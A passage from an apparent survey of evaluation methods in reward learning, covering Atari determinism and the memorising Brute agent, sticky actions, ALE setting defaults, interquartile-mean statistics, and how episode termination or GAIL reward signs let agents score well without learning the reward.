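Reporting the best saved policy is harder to defend in reward learning, because researchers need the true reward to identify that policy, and the experiment is supposed to hide the true reward. On a real task without a programmed reward, they would have to choose by the learned reward, which Ibarz and colleagues found to be an unreliable guide. Reporting the best of several seeds, as Brown and colleagues did for T-REX, also uses the true reward to select the result.

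Collapses as severe as Sarsa's in Centipede were unusual. Sarsa scored lower at 200 million frames than at 100 million in 10% of the games, and the drop was statistically significant in only three games. DQN was more erratic and reached its highest score at the last reporting point in only 35 of the 60 games. In Breakout, which nearly every Atari study of reward learning includes, its average fell from 75 at 50 million frames to 35 at 200 million. Machado and colleagues found no significant declines for DQN between 100 and 200 million frames, but they warn that their five runs per game may be too few to detect them. The original DQN results came from a single run.

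### Why Atari games repeat themselves

The Atari 2600 had no source of true randomness. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain how programmers worked around this. A game such as River Raid, in which enemies move unpredictably, computed a series of random-looking numbers from a starting value stored in the cartridge. The starting value was always the same, but the game advanced the series once per frame, even during the title screen. People rarely press start after exactly the same number of frames, so each game usually began at a different point in the series.

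A program can press start on exactly the same frame every time, and ALE resets each game to one fixed initial state. The emulator's current state and the joystick input then fully determine the next state, so the same inputs always produce the same game, including the movements of the "random" enemies. *STORI* (2025), which classifies environments by their kind of randomness, therefore places Atari without added randomness in its deterministic category.

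In such a game, an agent can ignore the screen and follow an open-loop policy, which is a fixed sequence of actions. A closed-loop policy chooses each action in response to what the agent observes. Most real tasks require a closed-loop policy because nobody can reproduce a situation exactly, but in the original ALE the two kinds of policy can earn the same score.

### The Brute

To show how far memorisation could go, some of the same researchers built the Brute, an agent that does little besides memorise. Bellemare and colleagues first described it briefly in 2015, and Machado and colleagues give the full algorithm.

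The Brute stores every game it has played in a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node stands for the complete history of actions and observations up to that point. Because the game is deterministic, the same actions always lead to the same node. The Brute then repeats the following steps:

1. It starts a new game at the root and, at each node, takes the action with the highest known value.
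2. Very occasionally it takes a random action instead. The chance falls as it revisits a node, and at a node it has visited 1,000 times it does this about once in 1,400 decisions.
3. When the game ends, it works backwards from the last node to the root and updates the value of each action it took.
4. It begins the next game, following the best path in the updated tree.

The update in step 3 is

$$\hat q(h,a) = r(h,a) + \max_b \hat q(h',b),$$

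where $h$ is the history so far, $r(h,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$, and $h'$ is the history that results. The last term is the best total that the Brute has ever collected from $h'$ onwards. Actions it has never tried count as minus infinity, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

For example, suppose the Brute's best game so far scored 300 points, with 120 earned before the 400th decision and 180 after it. In the next game it replays the first 399 decisions, then takes a random action. If it goes on to earn 200 points, the new action is worth 200 and the old one 180, so it will take the new action at this node in later games and score 320. If it earns only 150, it returns to the old path in the next game and can still score 300. One attempt is enough to compare the two actions, because in a deterministic game the same sequence of actions always leads to the same result.

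The Brute therefore improves its best game through small accidental changes and keeps every improvement. It stores what appears on the screen, but this adds no information because the actions already determine the screen. It also learns nothing that would help in a position it has not already reached.

In the 2015 evaluation, the Brute, which plays from a list of memorised moves, outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned to play.

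### Testing the Brute with sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions to solve this problem. At each frame, with a fixed probability, the emulator repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. They set the probability to 0.25 and trained the Brute, Sarsa and DQN for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions, on the five original tuning games. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes.

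| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), deterministic | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

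Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, the Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while DQN lost 11% in Asterix and nothing in Space Invaders. The new protocol's randomness therefore reversed the ranking of the two algorithms in both games.

In the other three games, the Brute lost to both learning agents even without sticky actions. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the Brute scored about 1 compared with 32 for the learning agents, perhaps because its rare random changes seldom produced a successful crossing to build on. The figure of 45 games out of 55 was measured under a different evaluation protocol and against weaker competitors, so it probably overstates how well memorisation would have done against DQN.

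Sticky actions were meant partly to leave the difficulty unchanged for agents that don't rely on determinism. Machado and colleagues conclude that they substantially lowered only the Brute's scores. However, Sarsa's score fell by 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders, and with 24 runs in each condition these drops are much too large to be chance. Machado and colleagues also compared their scores in all 60 games with earlier published ones, and both learning agents scored lower in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. Breakout and Pong are standard games for reward learning, and in both a paddle that moves a frame late can miss the ball. Scores with and without sticky actions are therefore not directly comparable, even for an agent that doesn't rely on determinism.

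Learning agents' rankings seem to be more stable than their scores. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for this kind of research, compares DQN with its later extension, Rainbow. Rainbow stayed ahead with sticky actions, although they usually lowered both agents' scores. In Space Invaders, however, they raised Rainbow's score. The framework turns sticky actions on by default.

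### How long does an action stick?

If the agent chooses action $a_t$ at frame $t$, the emulator carries out

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma, \end{cases}$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it carried out one frame earlier and $\varsigma$ is the stickiness, normally 0.25. If the new action is the same as the old one, sticking makes no difference.

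Suppose the Breakout paddle is moving left and the agent decides to move right, and keeps choosing right until the paddle turns. For the old action to run exactly $k$ more times, the emulator has to stick $k$ times in a row and then not stick. The probability is

$$P(k) = \varsigma^k(1-\varsigma) = 0.25^k \times 0.75.$$

The new action therefore takes effect at once with probability 0.75, after one frame with probability 0.19, after two with probability 0.05 and after three with probability 0.01. The average delay is $0.25/0.75$, or a third of a frame, which is under 6 milliseconds. Machado and colleagues had their agents repeat each action for five frames, so a new action never takes effect only if the emulator repeats the old one on all five, which happens about once in a thousand times.

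The 2017 preprint by Machado and colleagues swaps $\varsigma$ and $1-\varsigma$ in this formula, giving $(1-\varsigma)^k\varsigma$. That version implies that a new action takes effect at once only a quarter of the time and that the average delay is three frames, nine times the true figure. The journal version has the correct formula.

Such small delays hardly affect an agent that can see the screen, because if the paddle turns a frame late, the agent can adjust. But a memorised sequence only works if every change of action happens on the right frame. A sequence with 10 changes of action runs without any delay $0.75^{10} \approx 6\%$ of the time, and one with 50 changes does so less than once in a million attempts. The Brute can therefore almost never get back to the nodes where it has stored its best results, and has to treat nearly every game as new.

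Sticky actions don't catch every policy that ignores the screen. Hausknecht and Stone note that repeating actions has no effect on an agent that always chooses the same action. The idle Beam Rider policy described earlier would behave the same with or without sticky actions.

### Other ways to add randomness

Sticky actions developed from an earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, who tested three kinds of randomness on 61 games. They used two game-playing neural networks produced by an evolutionary algorithm. One had evolved in fully deterministic games and relied on memorised sequences, while the other had evolved with a random action 0.5% of the time. They reasoned that the right kind of randomness should hurt the first network's performance but not the second's.

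Starting each game with a random number of idle frames, up to 499, disrupted the memorising agent but also badly hurt the other one. Random actions disrupted the memorising agent even at a rate of 0.5%. Repeating the previous action worked best, because it hurt the memorising agent just as much but barely affected the other. This evidence is limited because each result comes from a single evaluation of the suite, but the larger tests by Machado and colleagues support the same conclusion.

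Other researchers had already adopted different solutions, most commonly starting each test game with a random number of "no-ops", frames in which the agent does nothing. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) gives the usual range as 0 to 30. This leaves the agent in full control, but the game is still deterministic once play begins. With at most 31 possible starts, an agent could in principle memorise 31 sequences, and Machado and colleagues warn that methods like the Brute still perform well. They add that no-ops have no effect in Freeway.

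Another approach starts the agent at a random point in a recording of human play. These human starts put it in a greater variety of situations, but again the game is deterministic from then on. The scores are also hard to interpret, because an agent that starts halfway through a game of Pong may no longer be able to reach the maximum of 21 points. The researchers also have to choose the starting points, which introduces the bias that ALE was supposed to prevent.

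Random frame skips, which OpenAI used in its Gym toolkit, are the closest alternative to sticky actions. Each action lasts for one of three equally likely numbers of frames. The randomness continues throughout the game, which defeats simple memorisation. However, the agent cannot react until the current action ends, and each new action starts immediately, so the agent has perfect reaction time. Sticky actions can delay a new action with no upper limit, although long delays are very rare.

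Another option is action noise, which occasionally replaces the agent's action with a random one. Many learning algorithms already explore this way, but random actions can be disastrous in games like Qbert, where the character hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life if it makes one wrong move near the edge. A sticky action, by contrast, can only repeat an action the agent chose a moment ago. If the agent is about to land on an edge cube, it can switch to doing nothing while still in the air, and the old action will almost certainly have stopped by the time it lands.

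Machado and colleagues chose sticky actions because they keep the game random throughout and work without frame skipping or changes to the emulator. Sticky actions also depend only on the agent's choice and the last action carried out, so the agent doesn't have to infer a long hidden history.

### What a replayed demonstration can score

The clearest evidence of what stored actions can achieve comes from Go-Explore. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) presented this method, developed for games with rare rewards, in *First return, then explore*. In its first phase, Go-Explore has no policy. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached and the actions that led to each one. It picks a situation, restores the emulator to that exact state, tries random actions from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. If it finds a higher-scoring route to a known situation, it replaces the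 old route.

The result is a list of actions for each game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the stored actions score 24,758, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Ecoffet and colleagues report superhuman sequences for all 55 games they tried. However, in their table of the hardest games, the score for Private Eye is 60,529, below the human average of 69,571.

In a second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues use these sequences as demonstrations to train a neural network with sticky actions switched on, and the network scores 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore uses the true reward in both phases, so it isn't a reward learning method, but it keeps the score of a recording separate from the score of a policy that learned from it. Ecoffet and colleagues also don't count other agents' results from mostly deterministic games. By their standard, the previous best score in Pitfall was zero, even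 though other agents had scored points there without sticky actions.

Studies of reward learning from demonstrations also need to distinguish agents that learn from programs that replay recorded inputs. A recording of human play includes every joystick input, and if the game is deterministic and starts from the same state, replaying those inputs in the emulator reproduces the human's score exactly. Under deterministic conditions, a program that replayed the expert's Montezuma's Revenge recordings from the 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues would have scored eleven times as much as the agent that learned from them. The program would have had no reward model or policy and would have learned nothing about the player's goals.

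A real agent is unlikely to copy a recording so literally, but one that has learned to imitate the expert's route can benefit from the same weakness, because in a deterministic game it rarely strays from the situations in the recording. Its score then shows that it can follow the route, not that it has inferred the goal. Sticky actions occasionally push the agent off the route, so it has to find its own way back. Researchers can also measure the problem by replaying the demonstrations under their benchmark's settings. If the replay scores about as well as the trained agent, the benchmark result is no evidence that the agent learned a reward.

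## How much do Atari settings change the ranking of methods?

Sticky actions are one of many settings that affect how an agent plays an Atari game. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) lists ten options in ALE itself and nine more in the libraries through which most researchers use it. Many of them change what the agent sees, what it can do or when its game ends, so two groups that both report a score on Breakout may have tested different tasks. Which of two algorithms scores higher can also depend on which games researchers include and how long they train the agents. Studies of reward learning have the same problems, and they usually use fewer games and fewer runs.

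### What the settings change

With the usual frame skip of 4, the agent receives one image for every four frames, and each pixel in that image takes the larger of its values in the last two frames. With a frame stack of 4, the agent's network receives the four latest images together. In Breakout, these show which way the ball is moving, which a single image doesn't.

Castro trained DQN with different values of each setting on five games, using five seeds, and the learning curves differed widely. Stacking more images made a difference, which implies that a single image leaves out information that matters. Castro therefore argues that researchers should treat ALE as a partially observable problem, in which the agent sees only part of the game's true state.

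The frame skip is easy to get wrong by accident. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports that its agents held each action for 16 frames, because ALE's current environments already apply a skip of 4 and a second layer of code applied another. These agents made fewer than four decisions a second, while most Atari agents make 15. All the Atari runs in the paper shared the setting, so comparisons between them are fair, but their scores are not comparable with other published ones. A longer skip also stretches anything measured in decisions. Discounting is applied per decision, for example, and 100 decisions take 6.7 seconds at a skip of 4 but nearly 27 seconds at 16. In preference learning, the usual 25-decision clip would grow from 1.7 seconds to 6.7, so the teacher would be comparing longer stretches of play.

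Researchers can let the agent choose among all 18 joystick actions or only those that have distinct effects in the game. In Phoenix, a shooting game, the second option cuts the 18 actions to 8. People originally played Pong and Breakout with a paddle controller, a dial that turns smoothly. Under either option, ALE replaces the dial with left and right moves, which give less precise control.

Rewards differ greatly in size from game to game, so most libraries clip each one to between −1 and 1, which lets the same learning rate work for every game. With clipped rewards, the agent cannot tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, and in Breakout bricks of every colour are worth the same. Christiano and colleagues clipped rewards in their Atari experiments, so their reference agent, "trained on the true reward", learned from the clipped version, but they scored it on the full one. In the hidden-reward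 test, an agent trained on preferences could therefore beat the reference agent partly because clipping had limited what the reference agent learned.

Some libraries end an episode when the agent loses a life, and others only when the game is over. Castro tested this option and the choice of action set with DQN, again with five seeds, and found that either can change the score a lot. The end of an episode also gives a reward learner a hint about the goal, so Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues hid it from their agents. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the end of the game with a small penalty. In Seaquest, where the agent steers a submarine that must surface for air, their agent never learned to surface, because the extra time it could spend shooting was worth more than the penalty. Its low Seaquest scores therefore reflect this setting as well as the quality of the learned reward.

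### Present defaults

Researchers who don't choose a setting get the default. The table combines ALE's defaults with those Castro lists for the popular libraries Gymnasium, Dopamine, CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3.

| Setting | Default | Where it is set |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions | Probability 0.25 | ALE |
| Frame skip | 4 | ALE |
| Joystick actions | Only those the game needs | ALE |
| Continuous actions | Off | ALE |
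| Longest episode | 108,000 frames (30 minutes) | ALE |
| No-ops at the start | Up to 30 | Library |
| Image size | 84 × 84 pixels, in grey | Library |
| Reward clipping | On | Library |
| Lost life ends the episode | Off in Gymnasium and Dopamine; on in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 | Library |

The last row matters most when comparing results, because a group that trains its own method in CleanRL and copies a rival's scores from a Dopamine paper is comparing scores on two different tasks. CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 also press the fire button at the start of each episode in games that wait for it. One policy described earlier held on to the ball in Breakout indefinitely, which these defaults would prevent.

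According to Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026), version 0.7.4 (February 2022) also changed the defaults of the standard "v5" environments, from a frame skip of 5 to 4 and from all 18 actions to the smaller set. The change was meant to match most papers since DQN, although it moved the action set away from the 2018 recommendations. The environments kept their names, so the name Breakout-v5 alone does not fully identify the task.

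Version 0.10.0 of the Arcade Learning Environment, released in September 2024, added continuous actions. An agent using them outputs three numbers for how far to push the joystick, in which direction, and whether to fire, rather than picking one of nine joystick positions. A push counts as a move only if it passes a threshold, 0.5 by default, and Castro notes that this sensitivity affects scores. Both kinds of action use the same emulator, so researchers can compare discrete and continuous agents on the same games.

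Castro, who helped create the continuous version, writes that it does not yet support paddles, but the Farama Foundation describes paddle games as the only ones that benefit from it. Version 0.12.0, released in May 2026, fixed an error that made the game perform the wrong action when an agent moved down and left. Continuous-action results from earlier versions may therefore need checking.

### Few runs and the interquartile mean

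A point in Pong is worth far more than a point in Qbert, so researchers rescale scores before combining games. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) gives the usual formula:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

Random play scores 0 and human play scores 1. The human score comes from one professional tester whom Mnih and colleagues hired for their 2015 work on DQN.

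A plain average of these scores can depend on one or two games in which agents do hundreds of times better than the tester. Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean (IQM) in 2021 to avoid this. It pools every run in every game, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Suppose two methods each have three runs in four games, with these human-normalised scores:

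| Game | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 |
| 4 | 5, 9, 10 | 2, 3, 4 |

A has a higher plain average than B, 2.4 against 1.3, entirely because of game 4. The IQM drops the three lowest and three highest of each method's 12 runs, which leaves an average of 0.70 for A and 0.90 for B. The choice of average therefore reverses the ranking. B, which ranks first under the IQM, does better in three of the four games.

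Three runs per game may not be enough to trust this result, so Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a bootstrap interval. A program draws three runs at random from each game's three, allowing repeats, and recalculates the IQM. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The intervals here are 0.55 to 0.85 for A and 0.83 to 0.97 for B. These intervals barely overlap, so B's lead is probably real.

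These bootstrap intervals cannot be used on the single runs with human labels in the 2017 and 2018 experiments, because with only one run per game, every draw returns the same run and the interval has no width. With three runs, the bootstrap understates the spread of an average by about 18%, because it draws only from those three.

The IQM can also stay the same when a method fails completely in one game. If all of Method A's runs in game 1 fell to zero, its IQM would still be 0.70. The IQM would likewise exclude T-REX's score of zero in Hero. Most importantly, the program resamples runs but not games, so a narrow interval is no evidence that the ranking would hold in games outside the test.

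### Which games decide the ranking

Castro demonstrated this last problem with DQN and Rainbow. He calculated each algorithm's IQM and 95% interval on several subsets of Atari games from earlier research, using five seeds per game. The ranking changed dramatically between subsets. Two groups could therefore each choose a previously used subset, follow the recommended statistics, and reach opposite conclusions.

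Results for individual games show how this can happen. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports scores for several algorithms trained for 10 million frames with ten seeds. The table gives the scores in three games often used in reward learning. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game, and MR.Q is the paper's own method.

| Game | DQN | Rainbow | DreamerV3 | MR.Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
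| Beam Rider | 869 | 5,982 | 5,635 | 2,299 |
| Breakout | 21 | 41 | 137 | 34 |
| Seaquest | 299 | 1,641 | 3,416 | 3,522 |

A different algorithm comes first in each game, but only DreamerV3's lead in Breakout is clear, since the intervals of the top two overlap in Beam Rider and Seaquest. Still, MR.Q scores well below Rainbow in Beam Rider and well above it in Seaquest, so the order of these two depends on the game.

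The same thing happens when the agents learn from preferences. Ibarz and colleagues compared their DQN agent, without demonstrations, with the A3C agent of Christiano and colleagues. DQN led in Enduro, as described earlier, and in Breakout (100 to 20), while A3C led in Beam Rider (10,000 to 3,000) and Qbert (13,000 to 5,800). A3C's lead in Qbert was with both agents' full label budgets. With about 3,300 labels each, DQN led 7,800 to 5,000. DQN scored higher with half the labels than with all of them, which suggests that much of this variation is noise between runs.

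In 2023, Aitchison and colleagues proposed Atari-5 to save computation without leaving each group to choose its own games. They chose the five games whose results best predict an algorithm's median human-normalised score over the whole suite: Battlezone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Qbert. Only Qbert is among the seven games that Christiano and colleagues used. Atari-5 predicts the median for agents that train on the game's own score, and this is not evidence that it predicts how reward learning methods rank.

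Even in ordinary reinforcement learning, researchers often add to the five games. *Deep Double Q-learning* adds six that earlier work had used to study one flaw in DQN. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) adds seven chosen for variety, including Pong for its delayed rewards and Ms. Pac-Man for its unpredictable ghosts.

Castro recommends analysing results game by game and looking for what the games where a method does well have in common. He would also like researchers to return to tuning on one set of games and testing on another. T-REX's experiments show the risk of tuning and testing on the same games. Brown and colleagues tuned GAIL, a rival imitation method, on Breakout and Pong using expert demonstrations, then tested it on both games using poor ones. It scored 0.28 in Breakout and −21 in Pong, the lowest possible score. GAIL may simply cope badly with poor demonstrations, but tuning it on expert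 ones is unlikely to have helped.

### How long to train

The standard training run of 200 million frames, about 38 days of play, dates from DQN. (Castro's paper mistakenly gives 38 hours.) The "100k" benchmark allows only 100,000 decisions, which is 400,000 frames or just under two hours of play, so it favors agents that learn quickly. Other papers have stopped at 4, 40 or 100 million frames, often to save computing time.

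Castro cites experiments by Ceron and colleagues (2024) in which the ranking of algorithms was highly sensitive to the length of training. He also describes a dispute over SimPLe, a method that learns a model of the game. Its creators reported that it beat Rainbow on the 100k benchmark, but van Hasselt and colleagues found Rainbow significantly stronger after tuning it properly. The original result therefore reflected Rainbow's settings as much as its algorithm. Even a change of optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's parameters, can affect a comparison. Replacing the original DQN's optimiser with a newer one significantly improved its scores.

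Short runs are also a problem for preference learning because the reward model needs time to improve. Ibarz and colleagues collected new labels and retrained their reward model after every 100,000 decisions, 500 times in total. On the 100k benchmark, their agent would have finished training before the first update, with a reward model fitted only to its earliest behaviour. Ranking preference methods at that length would barely test the cycle of play, labelling and retraining that makes them work.

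Castro also points out that agents usually train on discounted rewards, while researchers score them on the undiscounted total. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point earned 1,000 decisions from now, or just over a minute of play, has a weight of about 0.00004 in training but counts in full towards the score. He recommends that papers report the discounts used in training and scoring, and use the same scoring discount for every method they compare.

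### The protocol in reward learning papers

Three more recent studies apply reward learning to Atari. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid crowdworkers to compare 2,000 pairs of clips per game, then used the resulting reward model for offline reinforcement learning, which trains agents on a fixed set of recordings without further play. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) presents a method that learns from a mix of players with different skill levels. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) present QVIRL, which infers a range of plausible rewards from expert play instead of a single one.

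| Study | Games | Randomness | Seeds | Score reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 7 | 0–30 no-ops; sticky actions not stated | 3, or 1 with human labels | Curves of true reward, averaged over about 150,000 frames |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 9 | 0–90 no-ops; sticky actions not stated | 3, or 1 with human labels | Mean return after 50 million decisions |
| Brown and colleagues | 8 | Not stated with the experiments or in the appendices | 3 | Best seed's mean over 30 episodes |
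| Yuan and colleagues | 5 | Main text refers to an appendix for the environments | 3 | Mean raw score and standard deviation |
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* | 2 | Refers to the paper's general implementation | 5 | Mean over 10 episodes from late in training |
| Bajgar and colleagues | 2 | Main text refers to an appendix for the environments | Number not in the main text | Mean raw return and standard error |

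ALE has offered a setting for randomly repeated actions since June 2015, so it was available to all six groups. Leaving it off would matter most for Ibarz and colleagues, whose agent copied an expert's recorded joystick actions and could have started a game in at most 91 different ways. It would matter less for T-REX, because its reward model takes only the screen as input and its agent never receives the demonstrator's actions.

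Some other settings are unclear even in papers with long appendices. Ibarz and colleagues state that their agents chose among all 18 actions, but Christiano and colleagues do not say which set they used. They also write that they send the agent no signal when it loses a life, but a page later they list losing a life among the events that end an episode. The list may describe the standard software before their changes, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess whether it does.

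The number of seeds limits what we can conclude from the scores. Brown and colleagues report the best of three seeds, which on average lies 0.85 standard deviations above the typical run. Yuan and colleagues average their three seeds, but their data don't fully support their conclusion that agents trained on crowdworkers' labels consistently beat agents trained on a scripted teacher's.

| Game | Scripted labels | Crowdworkers' labels |
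|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

The crowdworkers' average is higher in all five games, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the gap is much smaller than the variation between seeds. Breakout shows a clear difference. Qbert probably does too, although three seeds are too few to be confident. If the five games had not included Breakout, the study would have little evidence that the source of the labels matters.

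The QVIRL paper compares methods on only two Atari games, and their ranking changes with the game and the measure. In Pong, where the maximum score is 21, three methods score almost the same: plain imitation of the expert gets 19.1, QVIRL 19.7 and IQ-Learn, an established method, 20.0. In Space Invaders, IQ-Learn scores 740 and QVIRL 701, a difference smaller than its standard error of about 52. Bajgar and colleagues therefore claim only that QVIRL is competitive. An older method, AVRIL, comes last in Pong at −5.2 but beats plain imitation in Space Invaders. QVIRL ranks first in both games when methods are judged by how well they predict the expert's actions in new recordings, although the paper calculates this figure slightly differently for QVIRL than for the others.

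Comparing scores across the papers would be even worse. T-REX scored 1,033 in Space Invaders after learning from 12 mostly poor games, and QVIRL scored 701 after learning from 20 expert ones. These scores don't show that T-REX is the better method, because its figure comes from the best of three seeds, the two systems use different learning algorithms, and neither paper ran the other's method. Training also lasted 1 million time steps in the 2024 study of demonstrators' expertise, but 50 million decisions in the study by Ibarz and colleagues.

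These papers already do one thing Castro asks: they report every game separately. Readers can see from the raw scores that T-REX failed at Hero or that a result depends on a single game.

### Is Atari saturated?

Many researchers now regard Atari as a solved benchmark. Agents passed the human tester's level years ago, and by 2023 one had passed it overall on the Atari 100k benchmark after less than two hours of play. Further gains are hard to achieve, so researchers who need to show an improvement have a reason to use other benchmarks.

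Castro defends ALE as a way to develop algorithms that researchers can transfer to new problems. This requires knowing why an algorithm works and which settings it depends on, and experiments that test this are easier to interpret on a familiar benchmark. He accepts that ALE may have outlived its usefulness if the goal is to play Atari well, but says that was never the purpose. Like ALE's creators, he sees it as an advantage that outsiders designed the games. Researchers have also extended ALE by hiding parts of the screen, listing the objects on it or adding more players. Castro answers the objection that language models have made video games irrelevant by arguing that those models grew out of decades of research that was not aimed at producing them.

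Castro co-wrote Dopamine and the continuous version of ALE, so he has a stake in the matter. He also acknowledges that years of tuning on the same games make it easier to overfit to them. But his experiments support his main point. If the choice of games can reverse the order of DQN and Rainbow, another record average score would provide little information, even on an unsaturated benchmark.

For reward learning, how much the settings change the ranking depends on the game. Pong is close to saturated, since simply imitating a good player earns nearly the maximum score. Montezuma's Revenge still leaves room for improvement, since the agent that learned from demonstrations and preferences fell far short of its expert. Agents with access to the game score have long done better there, so the remaining difficulty is largely learning without it.

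## Can an agent score well without learning the reward?

An agent can do well on a hidden-reward test even if its reward model has learned almost nothing about the goal. The environment may end the episode when the agent fails, or show the score on the screen. A fixed dataset may contain so much good behaviour that copying it is enough. To check for this, researchers can train a trivial-reward baseline, an agent whose reward is zero or another constant at every step, and measure how much worse it does than an agent trained on the true reward.

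### How the end of an episode reveals the goal

In the standard Hopper task, a one-legged robot hops forward until it falls, which ends the episode, or until it reaches a limit of 1,000 steps. Suppose one policy falls after 50 steps and another stays upright to the end. With a constant in place of the true reward, their returns are:

| Reward at every step | Falls after 50 steps | Stays up for 1,000 steps | Training favours |
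|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 50 | 1,000 | Staying up |
| −1 | −50 | −1,000 | Falling at once |

Discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$ shrinks the returns to about 40 and 100 in magnitude but doesn't change their order. A constant reward contains no information about hopping, but the robot still learns to keep its balance from +1 because the rule that ends the episode supplies the missing information. If every episode lasted 1,000 steps, both policies would earn the same return and the robot would learn nothing from the constant.

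The maintainers of imitation, an open-source library of reward learning and imitation algorithms, point out that a learner can solve CartPole or MountainCar by getting only the sign of the reward right. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and receives +1 per step until the pole falls. In MountainCar, it receives −1 per step until a car reaches the top of a hill.

Preferences between clips of equal length cannot show whether a constant reward is positive or negative, because they only identify differences in reward. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) tested this in *DERAIL*, a suite of small diagnostic tasks. In its two EarlyTerm tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. They used an implementation of the method of Christiano and colleagues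 that compared clips of equal length, so every comparison was a tie and the reward network kept its random starting values. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance. The failure came from this implementation, which ignored that some clips end an episode. Comparing whole episodes of different lengths would have revealed the sign.

Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes from their experiments for this reason. They regarded termination rules as a subtle source of supervision, and wanted feedback to be the agent's only guidance beyond what the environment contains. In the robot tasks, they replaced the rule that ended an episode after a fall with a penalty that the agent had to learn from feedback, like the rest of the reward. In Atari, they hid the end of each game from the agent. The scripted teacher counted the end of a game as a penalty in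 every game except Pong.

Christiano and colleagues also changed the true reward. They dropped the original robot tasks' penalties for large joint torques, because a person watching a clip cannot see the torques.

### Survival bias in adversarial imitation

Some imitation methods favour one sign from the start. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Its output $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that the expert took action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent earns more reward the higher this is. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, compare three common formulas for the reward:

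| Formula | Sign of the reward | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | Never negative | Prolongs the episode |
| $\log D$ | Never positive | Ends the episode early |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | Either, but mostly negative early in training | Ends the episode early at first |

The last formula comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Its value starts out negative because the discriminator can easily distinguish an untrained agent from an expert.

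Kostrikov and colleagues show the effect of the positive formula with three states. The expert moves from the first state to the second, then to the goal. A dawdling agent moves from the first to the second, back to the first, to the second again, and only then to the goal. The move from the first state to the second makes up half of each agent's moves, so a fully trained discriminator gives it $D = 1/2$. The move to the goal gets $2/3$ and the move back gets 0. The rewards are therefore 0.69, 1.10 and 0, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the returns are

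$$\text{expert: } 0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78,$$
$$\text{dawdler: } 0.69 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.69 + 0.99^3 \times 1.10 \approx 2.44.$$

The agent earns more by going round in a circle than by copying the expert. (Kostrikov and colleagues give the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms, but the comparison comes out the same way.)

The same bias helps in a task that rewards survival. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a Hopper agent an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. Without any demonstrations, the agent scored about 1,000, which was a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions scored. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus of 1 for every step upright, so a robot that stood still for a full episode would score about the same. A GAIL score of 1,000 on Hopper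 is therefore not evidence that the discriminator learned anything.

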